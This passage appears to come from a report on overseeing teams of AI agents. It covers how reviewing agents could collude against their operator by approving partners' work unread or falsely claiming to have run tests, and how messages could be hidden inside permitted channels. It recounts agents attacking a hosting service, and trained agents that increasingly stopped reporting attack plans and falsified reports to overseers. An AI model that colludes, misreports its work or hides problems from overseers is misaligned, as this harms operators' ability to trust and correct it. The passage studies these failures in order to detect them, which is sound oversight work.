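Low accuracy is less of a problem if the operator treats the result as a list of suspected steps to test. The harness can restore the state just before a suspected step, correct the error and let the team continue. If the team succeeds more often with the correction than without it from the same point, the suspicion was right. This takes several reruns with and without the correction because a failed run can succeed the second time by luck.

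### Good cooperation and collusion

A team of agents can outperform a single agent, with every member contributing, and still cooperate in a way its operator did not want. *Collusion* is cooperation against the principal's interests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July discussed their plans openly among themselves, but collusion can be harder to recognise than that.

In the Agensh teams of 128, agents picked reviewers with relevant experience and returned to them later. Two agents working on pandoc agreed that the author of a change would test it and a colleague would then check and merge it. After some failures, they agreed that the colleague would do all the updating, testing, checking and merging. In the team of 1,024, an author could ask several agents to integrate a change and hand it to the first one that gave a valid reply. Zhan and colleagues describe these arrangements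 as specialisation, and their account gives no sign of anything worse.

A team whose agents review each other's changes carefully could have the same high approval rate as one whose agents have agreed to approve changes unread, or one whose authoring agents have learned which reviewers ask the fewest questions. These teams would also exchange similar numbers of messages and follow the same written plan. Training can raise such numbers too. The share of Avalon-M1's team runs with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67% during training. A model judge counted a message as a review if it evaluated a teammate's work and gave a verdict, whether or not the verdict was right.

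A team whose agents really review each other's work handles bad work differently from a team whose agents have agreed to approve everything. In an Agensh team of 32, several agents had approved a change to a rebuilt version of the programming language PHP when another agent found a counterexample. The team withdrew the approval, the change's author fixed the problem, and the reviewers looked at the change again before one of them merged it. Agents that had agreed to approve each other's work would have had a reason to ignore the counterexample, so this episode is better evidence of real review than a large number of approvals.

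An operator can make such evidence easier to obtain by declaring which channels the agents may use. Any contact outside those channels is then a violation, whatever the agents wrote, although they can still hide messages inside permitted traffic. The operator also has to log what agents read, as well as what they write. In the Avalon harness, every agent can read every other agent's full run record. In software teams, specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another specialist's but sent the lead only 3.3 times as many messages, so a count of messages would greatly understate the lead's influence.

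The operator can also compare what agents write with what they do. If a reviewer writes that it ran the tests, the run record should contain the command that ran them. If the command is missing, the review can't be relied on, and the reviewer may have been either careless or colluding. Collusion is the more likely explanation if the mismatches occur mainly in reviews of particular partners' work, since carelessness would affect everyone's.

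To tell them apart, the operator of the converter team could plant 100 faulty changes in a copy of the project, half under the name of the reviewer's usual partner and half under the name of an agent it has never dealt with. If the reviewers approve 20 of the 50 from partners and five of the 50 from strangers, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they approve eight and five, it easily could be. Even a large difference could have an innocent cause, since a reviewer may trust a partner whose earlier work was sound. The operator would want to assign reviewers at random in either case, because the faulty changes get through.

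### Planting a member in the team

The operator can also plant an agent that behaves badly, rather than a faulty change, and watch how the others respond. Zarov and colleagues did this in a scenario based on the July incident. Planted agents pressed their teammates to join an attack on a simulated model-hosting service and to claim credit for a task nobody could solve. The researchers ran the scenario 30 times at each of ten points in training. No agent wrote to the hosting service or made the false claim in any run.

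With thirty clean runs at one point in training, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the formula used earlier. More worryingly, the agents became much less likely to report the plan after refusing, while a test that measured only refusal would have shown no change. Early in training, an agent reported the plan to the human evaluation team in 77% of runs. From step 150 of 200 onward, this happened in at most 3% of runs, although in most runs the agents still considered raising the alarm in their reasoning.

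Planted members can also be merely selfish, and the result then depends heavily on the rules. In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its allowance to put into a common pool. When agents could punish those who held back, Avalon-M1 contributed 94% to 97% at every point in training. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and then recovered to about half. An operator who tested the team only with punishment available would expect far more cooperation than the team would show without it.

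A lack of cooperation does not prove bad intent either. In another game, a stag hunt succeeded only if at least six of the eight agents joined it, while hunting a hare guaranteed a smaller reward. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their reasoning, the agents focused increasingly on the safety of the guaranteed reward but did not become more openly selfish. They had stopped relying on the others, so an operator might do better to show each agent what its teammates have committed to than to look for an agent to blame.

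### Rewarding the team as a whole

During training, Avalon-M1's developers added up the rewards earned by all members of a team and gave each member the same credit for the total. They deliberately did not try to determine who had contributed. A reviewer that approves everything therefore gains as much from an excellent builder's success as the builder does, and a reviewer that finds a real fault gets less credit if the team fails anyway.

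The method can still work because the model plays through each task many times, and useful behaviour turns up more often in teams that do well. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. But the reward becomes a weaker signal of each agent's contribution as teams grow. If n agents contribute equally and independently, each one's work accounts for only 1/n of the variation in the reward. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of runs even for nine agents, and they don't know whether the method would work for hundreds.

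Other developers have tried to assign credit and blame more specifically. Some estimate how the team would have done without a given agent, which requires extra computation, as leave-one-out does. The makers of Kimi K2.5 trained only the lead agent and left its helpers unchanged, partly because they could not tell which agent deserved the credit.

Holding individual agents accountable is also less effective in a team like Avalon-M1's, whose members are all copies of one model with different instructions. If the operator dismisses a reviewer for approving bad code, its replacement will have the same tendencies. Changing the role's instructions, tools or permissions is more likely to help. Retraining the model is also more likely to help, but it changes every other member too.

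A team can partly make up for weak outside checks if its members report one another, but the collective reward gave Avalon-M1 no reason to do so. In a scenario where agents could take control away from a human committee, none did. At the first checkpoint, at least one agent in every run raised a concern with an independent inspector, but from the 100th training step onward, this happened in at most 7% of runs. In another scenario, at least 99% of the agents refused to sign a falsified safety report at every checkpoint. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to under 40%, returned to 68% and ended at 53%.

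Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. They didn't train a comparable model on individual rewards, so the decline might have happened without a collective reward. They plan to try rewarding agents for reporting to outsiders. An operator who does the same would also have to penalise false reports, or the agents could earn the reward by reporting everything. Planting violations would let the operator do both, because the operator would know which reports are true.
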